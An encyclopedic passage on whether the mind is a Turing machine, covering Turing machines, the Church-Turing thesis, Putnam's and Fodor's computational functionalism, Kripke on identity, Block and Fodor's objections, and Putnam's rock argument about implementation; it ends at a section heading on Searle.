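# Is the Mind a Turing Machine? Identity, Implementation and Approximation

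## The claim that the mind is a Turing machine

The claim that the mind is a Turing machine is the best-known slogan of the computational theory of mind, a family of views in the philosophy of mind on which thinking is a kind of computation. A Turing machine, which the English mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936, is an abstract mathematical device with finitely many internal states that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a fixed table. Nobody has built a complete one, because it would need an unlimited tape. Philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists have used the idea since the 1940s to describe what a mind might be. Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, calls the computational theory the main paradigm in cognitive science. He adds that the name covers a cluster of positions rather than a single theory, and that their holders disagree about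 basic matters, such as which kinds of computation best explain human abilities.

### How a Turing machine works

The machine in Turing (1936), *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, has a tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or bears one symbol from a finite alphabet. A scanner sits over one square at a time, and the machine is always in one of finitely many states. A table of instructions has a line for each combination of state and scanned symbol, which specifies what the scanner writes, whether it then moves one square left or right, and which state comes next. If Q is the set of states and Σ is the alphabet, the table is a function from Q × Σ to Σ × {left, right} × Q. The tape and the scanner are only aids to intuition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, and a purely formal definition can omit them.

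Here is the table of a machine that adds one stroke to a row of strokes. It has two working states, q1 and q2, and it starts in q1 on the leftmost stroke.

| State | Scanned symbol | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | stroke | stroke | right | q1 |
| q1 | blank | stroke | left | q2 |
| q2 | stroke | stroke | left | q2 |
| q2 | blank | blank | right | halt |

Suppose there are strokes on squares 1 and 2 and blanks everywhere else. In state q1, the scanner reads the stroke on square 1, leaves it there and moves right. It does the same on square 2. Square 3 is blank, so the second line applies: the scanner prints a stroke and moves back to square 2, and the machine goes into state q2. The scanner then moves left over the strokes on squares 2 and 1, reaches the blank on square 0, moves right and halts on square 1, the first of three strokes. The run takes six steps. A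 row of n strokes takes 2n + 2 steps, and the same four lines work for a row of any length.

Turing used the term "complete configuration" for the symbols on the tape, the scanned square and the machine's state at a given moment. Each complete configuration determines the next.

If a row of n strokes stands for the number n, this machine computes f(n) = n + 1, an example the online textbook OpenDSA also uses. A function is computable if some Turing machine, started with any argument on its tape, halts with the function's value for that argument on the tape.

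### Finite automata and the universal machine

A Turing machine without its tape is a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a bounded memory. The philosopher Ned Block describes one in *What is functionalism* that has two states and accepts one input, "1". In the first state, an input makes it output "Odd" and switch to the second state. In the second, an input makes it output "Even" and switch back. Its latest output shows whether the number of inputs so far is odd or even, however many there are.

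No finite automaton can do the easy task of checking whether a row of a's is followed by an equally long row of b's, for rows of any length. Take an automaton with 100 states and the 101 rows that contain from 0 to 100 a's. At least two of these rows must leave it in the same state. If the b's that follow match only one of those two rows, the automaton still gives the same answer for both, so one answer is wrong. A Turing machine can do the task by crossing off an a and a b in turn until one kind runs out. A laptop and a brain both have finite memory, so if either is a computing machine at all, it is strictly speaking a finite automaton with an astronomical number of states. The Turing machine is an idealisation of such systems.

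Turing also showed that one machine, the universal machine, can simulate any other. To make this possible, he encoded each machine's table as a string of symbols. He wrote state number i as a D followed by i letters A, and symbol number j as a D followed by j letters C, with the blank as symbol 0. If the stroke is symbol 1, the first line of the table above becomes DADCDCRDA. When a whole table in this form is at the start of its tape, the universal machine finds the line that applies, carries it out, and goes on to write down the other machine's complete configurations one after another. The simulation is exact at every step, however long the run.

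Most Turing machines are not universal. The stroke machine, for example, can only add one. The philosopher Michael Rescorla argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* that one can therefore hold that the mind is a Turing-style system without holding that anyone could program it. The common objection that the mind is not a programmable, general-purpose computer does not refute this view.

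### What the machines cannot compute, and what a clerk can

Turing then replaced the letters in his strings with digits, so that every table became a whole number. His first example, a machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, has a 47-digit number. Turing machines are therefore countable, meaning that they can all be put in a list.

The functions that assign 0 or 1 to each positive whole number cannot all be listed. Given any list f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, the function g(n) = 1 − fₙ(n) differs from the nth function at the number n, so g is not on the list. These functions are therefore uncountable, while Turing machines are countable, so no machine computes any but countably many of the functions. Turing also found specific examples of what machines cannot compute. No machine can determine, from the description of an arbitrary machine, whether that machine will ever print a 0. The claim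 that the mind is a Turing machine therefore has content, because a mind that could answer this question correctly for every machine would not be a Turing machine.

According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following a step-by-step procedure. The American logician Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent proposal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* defines such a procedure as one that consists of finitely many exact instructions, gives its result after finitely many steps, and could be carried out by a human being with pencil and paper, without insight. Since this notion is informal, the usual view is that the thesis rests on evidence and has no strict proof. The evidence is very good, because logicians have tried to make the notion exact in very different ways, using substitution rules,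 recursive definitions and idealised registers, and have arrived at the same functions each time. Kurt Gödel found Church's proposal unsatisfactory and seems to have accepted the thesis only when he saw Turing's version.

The Church–Turing thesis concerns a human being who works by rote. It does not cover what the same person does when thinking about something else, or what brain tissue does. Claims about physical systems in general are called the physical Church–Turing thesis, and they need separate evidence.

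### How the claim entered the study of mind

In 1936 the word "computer" meant a person who did calculations, and Turing defended his definition of computability by describing one at work on squared paper. He assumed that this person can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance, alters one symbol at a time, and shifts attention by no more than a fixed distance. What the person does next depends on the symbols in view and on his or her "state of mind". Turing took the number of symbols and the number of relevant states of mind to be finite, because if there were infinitely many of either, some would be so similar that the person would confuse them. A machine with one state for each state of mind can then do the same work.

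The argument assumes very little psychology, as another version of it makes clear. In that version, the clerk does a single step at each sitting and leaves himself a note of instructions for the next, and the note replaces the state of mind. The reasoning also runs only from the clerk to the machine. In *The Computational Theory of Mind*, Colombo and Piccinini stress that being able to mimic reasoning with a Turing machine does not imply that people reason as the machine does. They do not find that stronger claim in Turing's 1936 paper.

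The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts are credited with the first explicit link between Turing's machines and the brain. A typical neuron either fires or does not. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), they treated its firing as the truth of a proposition and its silence as the falsity of one. A neuron that needs two active inputs to fire then works as a logical "and", and one that needs a single input works as an "or". They assumed that each neuron has a fixed threshold, that the only significant delay is at the synapse, that a single inhibitory signal prevents firing, and that the wiring never changes.

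On these assumptions, one can design a net to a given specification. McCulloch and Pitts designed one to reproduce an illusion in which a cold object feels warm if it touches the skin for only a moment. In their net, the neuron for warmth fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier and was silent two steps earlier. They conjectured that nets of this kind could serve as the control unit of a Turing machine, and Stephen Kleene proved this in 1956. But a net of n such neurons has at most 2ⁿ patterns of firing, so on its own it is a finite automaton and needs an external tape to form a Turing machine.

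The thresholds of real neurons drift with the chemistry of the cell, and learning alters the connections between them. For their calculus, McCulloch and Pitts replaced such nets with fictitious ones that behave equivalently but have fixed thresholds and connections. They cautioned that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation".

Philosophers usually trace the claim to Hilary Putnam, but his early papers, which Piccinini (2004) reviews in *Functionalism, computationalism, and mental states*, are more hesitant than this suggests. In 1958 Putnam and Paul Oppenheim proposed, as a hypothetical model of the brain, a network of neurons that would amount to a Turing machine. In 1960 Putnam compared mental states to the states in a machine's table and brain states to the physical states of the hardware, but in the same paper he rejected the claim that humans are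 machines. In a 1962 lecture he considered it "somewhat unlikely" that either the mind or the brain is a Turing machine, mainly because the links between mental states are probably matters of chance and time delays probably matter.

Putnam committed himself to a version of the claim in 1967, in a paper reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975). He proposed that pain is a state of a probabilistic automaton, a machine related to Turing's. Its table gives only the probability of each next state, and sensory inputs and motor outputs replace the tape. The view that mental states are states of an abstract machine, whatever the machine is made of, is now called machine functionalism.

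Putnam's student Jerry Fodor emphasized the machine's symbols rather than its states. A machine table has finitely many states, and they have no parts. But a person seems able to think indefinitely many thoughts, and anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor argued that thinking takes place in an inner language, whose sentences the mind stores and rearranges by mechanical rules, much as a Turing machine manipulates the marks on its tape. The mind can then form new thoughts by combining familiar words in new ways. Fodor called this approach "the only game in town". But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* reports that by 2001 he limited computation to peripheral processes, mostly perceptual ones, and held that it could not explain central reasoning.

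### Computationalism and functionalism

Putnam and Fodor left readers with two doctrines that are easy to confuse, functionalism and computationalism. Functionalism is a view about what makes a mental state the state it is. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state stands in the right relations to injury, crying out, and other mental states such as worry. Block's automaton illustrates this, since being in its first state consists only in what an input would then cause. Computationalism is the view that mental processes are computations and that their being computations explains them.

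Piccinini argues that neither functionalism nor computationalism entails the other. If the relations that make a state pain depend on continuous chemical changes that do not amount to computation, functionalism could still be true, but computationalism would be false. Or the brain might compute, while a belief is the belief it is because of what it represents, or a pain is a pain because of how it feels. Computation would then explain how mental states follow one another, but not what makes them the states they are. Fodor's position needs only computationalism, and he complained in 2000 about the "widespread failure" to tell the two apart. Evidence of computation in the brain, however good, therefore does not settle what a mental state is.

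### Why nobody means Turing's exact machine

No one defends the claim that the mind is literally a Turing machine. Rescorla writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that no one regards Turing's precise formalism as a plausible model of mental activity, and he gives five reasons.

A Turing machine begins and ends with symbols on a tape, whereas a mind receives stimulation from the retina and sends signals to muscles. The tape is infinite, while a brain is finite. The tape also lacks addresses, so the scanner must make 999 moves to get from square 1 to square 1,000, while an ordinary computer goes directly to a numbered memory location. The psychologist C. R. Gallistel and the computer scientist Adam King have argued for this reason that addressable memory is the better model of the mind. A Turing machine's processor executes one instruction at a time, but many parts of a mind might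 work in parallel. The machine is also deterministic, whereas a mental state might have several possible successors, each with some probability.

Some of these departures weaken the claim less than others. Parallel processing and addressable memory change the speed and order of the work, but a plain Turing machine can still compute every function that an ordinary parallel computer can, by simulating the processors in turn. Chance is a bigger problem, because a deterministic machine can calculate probabilities that are computable numbers but can't choose its own next step at random. If the mind's memory is finite, the mind is only a finite automaton, which is less powerful than a Turing machine. A device that takes in one argument, prints one value and halts is also the wrong kind of model for an animal that uses its senses and muscles to keep responding to its surroundings.

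Defenders of the theory accept all five changes and speak of "Turing-style" computation, but they do not mean this as a metaphor. In Rescorla's account, the classical theory holds that the mind is literally a computing system, and that a suitable abstract model would be a literally true description of reasoning, decision-making and other core mental processes.

### Identity or close resemblance

An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* distinguishes the literal view that the mind is a Turing machine from the practice of modelling features of the mind on a computer. Someone can build such models without believing the literal view, because a model can match something closely without being the same kind of thing, as a tide table does with the sea.

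Putnam compared the literal view with "water is H2O" and "light is electromagnetic radiation" to show what it would commit one to. These are discoveries that no one could have made by reflecting on the meaning of the words. They also put an end to certain questions. Someone who says only that light always accompanies electromagnetic radiation still has to explain what light is and why the two go together, but someone who says that light is the radiation does not, because they are the same thing.

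But Putnam's 1962 lecture also suggests a much weaker reading. He held that a Turing machine can simulate an automaton with probabilities and time delays as closely as one likes, so no empirical data could decide whether the mind is a Turing machine or one of these more complicated automata. Piccinini remarks that Putnam justified neither the premise nor the inference. If Putnam was right, though, a Turing machine could match a mind to any degree of accuracy without the mind being a Turing machine. The slogan could then be read as an identity claim, like "water is H2O", or only as the claim that a machine could closely simulate the mind.

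## What "is" can mean: identity, description and realisation

The sentence "the mind is a Turing machine" has the same grammar as "Franklin was an inventor", but its defenders often compare it with "water is H2O". English speakers use "is" for several relations, and each needs its own evidence. The word can mean that two names refer to one thing, that a thing belongs to a kind, that two properties turn out to be a single property, or that one thing makes up another.

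### One and the same thing

In the strictest sense, "a is b" means that there is one thing with two names. Such a claim has to obey Leibniz's law, the principle that identical things share all their properties: if x = y and Fx, then Fy. The American philosopher Saul Kripke found the law as evident as the law of contradiction, as Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), recalls. Applied to the slogan, it yields a short argument:

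1. Whatever is true of a thing is true of anything identical with it.
2. A Turing machine is a mathematical object.
3. Mathematical objects have no dates, causes or effects.
4. Minds have dates, causes and effects.
5. Therefore no mind is identical with a Turing machine.

Premise 1 seems to fail for properties that involve knowledge. A woman may know that she is in pain and know nothing about her brain, but it would be rash to infer that her pain is not a state of her brain. Putnam answered that one can also know that a stove is hot without knowing that molecules exist, even though temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy. The example shows only that the two concepts differ. Kripke attributes the supposed counterexamples to the law to confusions, such as taking a phrase to express a genuine property when it does not. Having a date, however, is a genuine property that does not depend on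 what anyone knows about it.

Premise 2 follows from the usual formal definition. Malicki (2021), in *A Formal Analysis of the Concept of Behavioral Individuation of Mental States*, defines a Turing machine as a quadruple of states, alphabet, starting state and table. A quadruple has no date of origin and cannot be heated or dropped. Someone who doubts that mathematical objects exist will reject the identity even more readily, since minds do exist.

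That leaves premise 4. A person's mind did not exist a thousand years ago, an anaesthetic interrupts it, and its decisions move the person's arms and legs. If a mind were instead as abstract as a novel, and only its copies existed at particular times, the anaesthetic would interrupt something other than the mind, and the slogan would no longer be about what psychologists study.

The argument is sound if "Turing machine" means the quadruple. But engineers also use the names of machines for physical equipment. Eliasmith (2002), in *The Myth of the Turing Machine*, finds a similar ambiguity in "computational system", which can mean a thing that computes or the abstract set of computations it performs. He accuses functionalists of switching between these meanings when they argue that minds do not depend on what they are made of. He objects that cognitive systems are things that compute, whereas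 a Turing machine completely describes only the computations.

Eliasmith imagines a four-state adding machine built once in silicon and once from water pipes, with the same table for both. If each device were strictly identical with the table, they would be identical with each other, and one could not be destroyed while the other survived. So a device is a Turing machine only in the sense that the abstract machine correctly describes it. In that sense, premise 2 is false, and the argument from Leibniz's law does not refute the slogan. But this reply reduces the slogan to the claim that the mind belongs to a kind.

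### A member of a kind

In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), the philosopher and psychologist U. T. Place gives a test for telling membership from closer relations. One can sensibly add "and nothing else" to "his table is an old packing case", but "giraffes are tall and nothing else" is nonsense, because tallness is only one of the things that are true of a giraffe. "The mind is a Turing machine" is likewise compatible with the mind being many other things.

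Some Turing machines, such as the one that adds one stroke, have no mind. Speaks (2005), in *Kripke on the necessary a posteriori III*, makes the same kind of point about "cats are animals", which philosophers sometimes list among scientific identities but which is better read as "for every x, if x is a cat, then x is an animal". Read this way, "the mind is a Turing machine" means that anything with a mind is a Turing machine, and it leaves open what distinguishes minds from adding machines.

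Realising a machine table may also be too easy a condition to satisfy. Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, credit Putnam with the example of the "null" machine, which has one state and stays in it. If nothing that happens to a stone counts as a change of state, the stone realises the null machine. Putnam conceded that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description. So saying that the mind realises a machine table tells us little until someone specifies what a physical system must do to implement a given table, and which tables belong to minds.

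### Being in pain and being in a machine state

In 1967, Putnam equated the property of being in pain with the property of being in a certain functional state, much as a physicist equates having a temperature with having a mean molecular energy. He did not equate a mind with a machine table. The argument about dates does not count against Putnam's proposal, because the property of being in pain has no starting date either, although particular pains do.

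Block shows how such a property could be defined, using the two-state automaton that reports "Odd" and "Even". Call its first state S1. To be in S1 is to be an x for which there are two properties P and Q such that:

- if x is in P and receives a "1", it goes into Q and emits "Odd";
- if x is in Q and receives a "1", it goes into P and emits "Even";
- x is in P.

The definition does not specify what the device is made of. P and Q are whatever properties of the device fill the two places, so they may be voltages in one device and water levels in another. A functionalist expects to define pain in the same way, with far more places to fill.

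Putnam's hypothesis about pain has four clauses. First, every organism that can feel pain is a probabilistic automaton. Second, every such organism has at least one description of a certain kind. An organism has a description if it has distinct states related to each other, to its senses and to its movements by the probabilities in some machine table. Third, no organism that can feel pain divides into parts that each have a description of that kind. Putnam included this clause so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single organism that feels pain. Fourth, for each description of that kind, there is a set of sensory inputs such that an organism with that description is in pain exactly when some of its inputs belong to the set. Putnam expected the right kind of table to include something like a ranking of preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal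 damage to the body.

Putnam preferred this hypothesis to the theory that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain because of animals like the octopus. The brain theorist needs one physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and molluscs share whenever they are in pain and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. The theory must also hold for every other mental state, so a single one, such as hunger, with different chemistry in mammals and octopuses would refute it. Similar behaviour, however, is some reason to expect similar functional organisation. The argument is about likelihood and gives no direct evidence that the shared organisation exists, and Putnam admitted that the hypothesis was vague. The hypothesis also does not depend on what a system is made of, and Putnam pointed out that even a body together with a soul could be a probabilistic automaton.

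### Tables, packing cases and brains

Putnam's identity claim is not true by definition, but Place had already explained why that is no objection. He distinguished the "is" of definition from the "is" of composition. "A square is an equilateral rectangle" is true because of what the words mean, while "His table is an old packing case" is true because of what the table is made of, which we can learn only by observation.

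Place's better example is a cloud. From a distance we see a white, fleecy mass, and from inside we see a fog of droplets. Nobody can make both observations at once, and "cloud" does not mean "mass of droplets", since a fairy tale can describe a cloud solid enough to walk on. We still take the cloud and the mass of droplets to be one thing.

An observer can fly from one view of a cloud to the other, but can't move between the views of lightning and electric charge in this way. Regular correlation is too weak a reason to identify the two. The tides correlate with the phases of the moon, but nobody thinks a record of tides is a record of the moon's phases. Place argued that we treat two sets of observations as observations of one event when the scientific account immediately explains the everyday observations. Lightning meets this standard because an electric discharge in the air produces the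 visual stimulation that makes people report a flash. By the same standard, a machine whose states merely correlated with a person's thoughts would not be that person's mind. The machine's operation would have to explain why the person acts and reports as they do.

The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart also defended the view that sensations are brain processes, but in *Sensations and brain processes* he used "is" in a stricter sense, as in "7 is identical with the smallest prime number greater than 5". A packing case may be twenty years older than the table someone made of it, so if the two were strictly identical, they would violate Leibniz's law, which says that identical things share all their properties. If the case only makes up the table, there is no conflict.

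A table of instructions is abstract and not made of anything, so composition cannot relate a brain to it directly. That relation is called realisation. A brain realises a machine if its physical states fill the places in the table, as voltages fill Block's P and Q. The slogan then amounts to two claims, that the brain realises a certain machine and that having a mind consists only in the running of that machine. A neuroscientist could establish the first claim and still have no argument for the second.

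### Why a true identity could not have been false

An identity such as "water is H2O" is substantive partly because it explains things. Putnam expected an identity between pain and a functional state to be explanatory too. Psychologists could combine it with facts about which organisms have which machine tables to derive the laws of psychology, and the functional state would explain pain behaviour instead of only accompanying it.

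Because such identities are discoveries, philosophers used to think that they were contingent, meaning that they might have been false. *Kripke on Mind Body Identity* (2015) attributes this view to the theorists who identified sensations with brain states. Kripke rejected it with a proof of a few lines. Everything is necessarily identical with itself. So a has the property of being necessarily identical with a. If b is a, then by Leibniz's law b has that property too. Therefore a and b are necessarily identical. (The proof sets aside the complication that a might not have existed at all.)

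The first Postmaster General of the United States was the inventor of bifocals, but this could have been otherwise. Kripke explains that "the inventor of bifocals" would have picked out someone else if someone else had invented them. He calls a name such as "Franklin" a rigid designator because it picks out the same person in every situation we consider. A true identity statement between two rigid designators is necessarily true. Kripke held that "water", "heat" and "pain" are also rigid.

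Speaks doubts that this extends so smoothly to general terms. The word "cat" applies to different animals in different possible situations, and to none in a world without cats, so it is unclear in what sense it always picks out the same thing. Kripke's examples are still persuasive. If the world's gold mines had contained only iron pyrites, we would say that they contained something else that looked like gold, not that gold was a compound.

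Kripke explains why it seems that heat might have turned out not to be the motion of molecules. We pick out heat by a sensation, which something else could have caused and which molecular motion could have failed to cause. But we do not pick out pain by a further sensation that it causes, and whatever feels exactly like pain is pain. So if it seems possible for a brain state to occur without pain, we cannot explain away that impression in the same way. If the brain state really could occur without pain, it is not pain.

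The same reasoning applies to machine states. If being in pain is being in functional state M, then it is impossible to be in M and feel nothing. Block and Fodor wrote in 1972 that, for all anyone knew, two states might have the same connections to inputs, outputs and other states while only one of them involved any feeling. They allowed that a functionalist could reply that the laws of nature rule this out. If Kripke is right, that reply supports only a correlation between M and pain, not an identity, unless the laws of nature could not have been different.

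How much this counts against the slogan depends on how far one trusts intuitions about what is possible. Kripke thought his considerations counted heavily against the usual forms of materialism, but he also wrote that the failure of the standard replies did not prove that there were no others. *Heat and Pain Identity Statements and the Imaginability Argument* challenges his contrast between the two cases to try to defend identity theory against his conclusion. The argument is also strongest for states that have a distinctive feel. It is much less clear that a belief that 7 is prime has one, and computational theories are best at describing beliefs and reasoning. The argument does not apply to a claim of realisation, since a brain that realises a certain table might well have realised another if it had been wired differently.

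### Too many thoughts for the table

Block and Fodor attacked a stricter theory than the one in Putnam's four clauses. On this theory, every organism with a psychology has a unique best description as a probabilistic automaton, and each of its psychological states is identical with one state in that automaton's table. They thought their objections, taken together, were fairly decisive.

Two states in a machine table are the same only if they lead to the same outputs and the same next states with the same probabilities. Suppose that you are most likely to say "damn" when you stub your toe and I am most likely to say "darn". If pain is a table state, you and I do not have the same kind of pain. A state that leads to different states is itself different, so if every state can eventually lead to every other, two automata that differ in a single state have no states in common. People with slightly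 different habits would then share no mental states.

An automaton is in only one state at a time, whereas a person can be in pain while thinking about lunch, and both may affect what the person does. Block and Fodor suggested that a set of automata working in parallel would be a better model. We can construct a single automaton equivalent to the whole set, but its states would no longer correspond one to one to the person's thoughts and feelings.

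Block and Fodor's best-known objection is that a person can go on believing that 1 + 1 = 2, that 2 + 2 = 4, that 3 + 3 = 6, and so on, while a machine table has only finitely many states. A table with a thousand states has none left for the thousand-and-first belief, and any longer table also runs out. No one may ever hold more than finitely many beliefs, but Block and Fodor attributed that limit to memory and lifespan, because nothing in a person's grasp of arithmetic stops the list at a particular sum. The theory wrongly attributes it to the number of states, which would stay finite even if the automaton had endless tape and time.

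They also considered whether some psychological law might make most propositions unbelievable, leaving only finitely many that people could believe. But even if no one can believe absurd sums such as 2 + 2 = 17 or 2 + 2 = 147, infinitely many correct sums remain.

The states in a table also have no structure. Believing that P is in some way part of believing that P and Q, but state 17 is not part of state 42, and swapping their numbers would not change the machine. Block and Fodor compared thoughts with sentences, which speakers build from a fixed vocabulary by rules they can apply repeatedly. This explains why there is no longest sentence and why sentences resemble one another, but a list of states does not explain the same features of thought.

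None of this shows that people are not automata. Block and Fodor distinguished the states listed in a machine's table from its computational states, which include any state definable in terms of its inputs, outputs and table states. For example, having just gone through 372 table states is a computational state, and so is having just proved a theorem. There is no finite limit on the number of computational states, and psychological states might correspond to some of them.

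Fodor's language of thought makes this suggestion more specific by moving thoughts from the machine's states to the symbols on its tape. A machine with one state for believing, one for hoping, and the words "John", "Mary" and "loves" can write four sentences of the form "John loves Mary", so it can have eight attitudes. Adding the word "and" removes any limit on the length of a sentence. Malicki gives the example of a man named Jones, who expects to meet Cecil at the railway station. Jones's machine is in the state for expecting, while its scanner points to a string on the tape that means "meet Cecil at the railway station".

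A thought is now all or part of what Turing called a complete configuration, which is the machine's state, the tape and the scanner's position together. This answers the objection about numbers and much, but not all, of the objection about structure. The string "P or Q" contains "P" just as "P and Q" does, yet someone who believes that P or Q need not believe that P. The difference has to come from the machine's rules for using "or" and "and". The change doesn't help with pains, since a pain is not an attitude to a sentence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rescorla notes that Fodor's theory covers only states such as belief and desire, whereas Putnam's was meant for mental states in general. He also thinks the two objections about thoughts are perhaps not decisive, because a machine functionalist could deny having to explain how thoughts are related.

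### Some machine or this machine

Many arguments for the slogan establish only that some Turing machine would match a person's behaviour. Block and Fodor pointed out that once an organism is dead, its lifetime of inputs and outputs forms a finite record, provided one describes it in finitely many symbols. A machine with that record written into its table would give the same outputs for the same inputs. It does not follow that the organism had a unique best description as an automaton, still less that its thoughts were states of that machine. Block and Fodor considered it of no interest that some automaton can model a given organism, and thought the interesting claim was that one automaton is its best model.

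One can also hold a computational theory of mind without saying which Turing machine a mind is. Pruss (2024), in *A version of computationalism*, proposes that any Turing machine that simulated a normal adult accurately enough would behave as the adult does and have analogous mental states, even without a soul or any other nonphysical part. This claim is strong because it covers every such simulation, but it does not identify anyone's mind with any of them.

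We cannot identify a machine from its behaviour alone. For example, the stroke machine in the previous section computes n + 1 by moving to the right-hand end of the row, adding a stroke and moving back. The following machine computes the same function by adding a stroke on the left. It starts in state r1 on the leftmost stroke.

| State | Scanned symbol | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
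| r1 | stroke | stroke | left | r1 |
| r1 | blank | stroke | left | r2 |
| r2 | blank | blank | right | halt |

With strokes on squares 1 and 2, the scanner steps left to square 0, prints a stroke there, moves to square −1, finds it blank, returns to square 0 and halts. The result is three strokes, as before. (The machine never reads a stroke in state r2, so that line does not matter.) The two machines give the same answer for every n, so they are weakly equivalent, and someone who saw only the questions and answers could not tell which machine was at work. But for a row of 1,000 strokes, the original takes 2,002 steps and this one takes three.

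An observer who watched the tape could tell these two machines apart, but machines can also differ in ways that the tape doesn't show. Suppose we split the original machine's state q1 into two states, q1a and q1b. When the new machine reads a stroke in one of these states, it switches to the other, and otherwise both states work as q1 did. The new machine prints the same marks and makes the same moves as the original at every step. But as it crosses the row, its state registers whether the number of strokes so far is odd or even, and the original's state does not. If machine states were mental states, one of these minds would keep track of something that the other ignored, and nothing on the tape would reveal it.

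Malicki proved that for every Turing machine there is one that matches it in tape and scanner position throughout, and whose states all differ in the behaviour they can lead to. The proof works by removing duplicate states. In the example, redirecting the step from q1a to q1b back to q1a leaves no step leading to q1b. Deleting q1b then gives back the original machine. Malicki concludes that machine functionalism on its own allows mental states to be reduced to behaviour, which Putnam wanted to avoid. Anyone who defends the larger machine as a model of a mind therefore needs evidence other than behaviour, though the theorem does not show that the smaller machine is the right model.

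The natural place to look is inside the head. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes Martians who behave indistinguishably from humans, until psychologists on both planets compare findings and discover that the underlying mechanisms are very different. Eliasmith is less hopeful about what such an inspection could show. An investigator who found the silicon adder and the water adder, without knowing what they were for, might describe them molecule by molecule, produce two enormous, dissimilar tables, and never find the four states their designers had in mind. With enough freedom in choosing what counts as a state, the investigator might also match the water adder to a machine with a randomly chosen table. He infers that equivalence between Turing machines is both too hard and too easy to find in physical systems to be informative. That inference depends on there being no principled limit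 on which physical states may fill the places in a table, and *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* develops an account of implementation that sets a strict limit.

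## What it takes for a physical system to implement a Turing machine

A Turing machine is a mathematical object, so a brain can be a Turing machine only in the sense of implementing one, or "realising" one, as Putnam put it. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a physical system to implement a Turing machine. If the requirements are so weak that a rock implements every machine a brain does, then "the brain implements a Turing machine" is true but uninformative about brains.

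### The simple mapping account

In 1960 Putnam wrote that a machine table describes a physical machine if the machine has an internal state for each column of the table and follows the table's instruction for every combination of state and scanned symbol. According to the 2010 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, this does not explain what counts as a symbol or as scanning one. Putnam and others soon dropped those notions and required only that a series of physical states match a series of computational states. Peter Godfrey-Smith later named this the simple mapping account.

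Suppose that an abstract machine goes from state s1 to state s2, and a physical system goes from state p1 to state p2:

```
abstract machine:    s1 ----> s2
                     :        :
physical system:     p1 ----> p2
```

The machine's table gives the upper arrow and physics gives the lower one, but the dotted lines need explaining. On the simple mapping account, they stand for any mapping f from physical states to machine states that preserves the transitions. That is, whenever the system is in a physical state p, f must map its next physical state to the successor of f(p). Starting at p1, going up and then right leads to s2, and so does going right and then up.

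A temperature or a voltage can take uncountably many values, while a machine table has finitely many states. So f has to map many physical states to the same state in the table, just as an engineer counts every voltage close to zero as "0". The simple mapping account doesn't restrict which physical states can be grouped together.

### Putnam's rock

In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam used this freedom to prove a startling theorem. Every ordinary open system, meaning one that its surroundings can affect, implements every finite automaton that has no inputs or outputs. The philosopher David Chalmers reproduces the proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* For a rock, it goes as follows:

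1. Take an automaton with two states, A and B, each of which leads to the other. Over seven steps it goes through ABABABA.
2. Take a rock and the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07.
3. Call the rock's complete physical condition at a moment, in perfect detail, its maximal state. Putnam argued that the rock is never in the same maximal state twice, because electromagnetic and gravitational signals from some natural clock constantly reach it.
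4. Let r1 be the set of all maximal states that the rock passes through in the first minute, r2 the set for the second minute, and so on up to r7. By step 3, no two of these sets overlap.
5. Say that the rock is in state a when its maximal state belongs to r1, r3, r5 or r7, and in state b when it belongs to r2, r4 or r6.
6. Map a to A and b to B.

| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
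|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of maximal states | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | r5 | r6 | r7 |
| Rock's state | a | b | a | b | a | b | a |
| Automaton's state | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

The rock's transitions match the automaton's, so on the simple mapping account the rock implements the automaton. The same seven sets would work for any other automaton. If one went through ABCCCCC, we would map r1 to A, r2 to B and the other five to C. The mapping requires only that the rock never repeats a maximal state. Some readers object that Putnam's states change with time, but Chalmers considers this a misreading. We use the clock times only to specify which maximal states belong to a and which to b, and membership of the two groups never changes.

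Unlimited pancomputationalism is the view that every physical system implements nearly every computation. Its best-known illustration, which predates Putnam's proof, is a pail of water imagined by the philosopher Ian Hinckfuss. William Lycan first discussed the example in print in 1981. So much goes on among the molecules in the pail that some of it might, by chance, match a human being's program for a short time. Putnam's argument about a rock does not rely on such a coincidence.

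Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, describes what we would lose if unlimited pancomputationalism made computational descriptions empty. Suppose a laptop takes time proportional to n² to sort a list of n numbers. A programmer explains this by saying that the laptop uses selection sort, and that with merge sort the time would have grown only as n log n. But if the laptop implements every program, it also implements merge sort, and the explanation fails. We also couldn't predict a robot's path through a maze from its path-finding program, because the robot would also be implementing programs that lead elsewhere.

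Putnam conceded that one cannot assign inputs and outputs as freely as internal states. For automata with inputs and outputs, he argued only that any system with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. Chalmers gives the example of two automata that print 0 whatever number they receive, but one of them first works out whether the number is prime. If Putnam is right, a device built as the simpler automaton also implements the one that tests for primes. Mental states would then depend only on behaviour, and functionalism would reduce to the behaviourism it was supposed to replace.

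### Searle on who assigns the symbols

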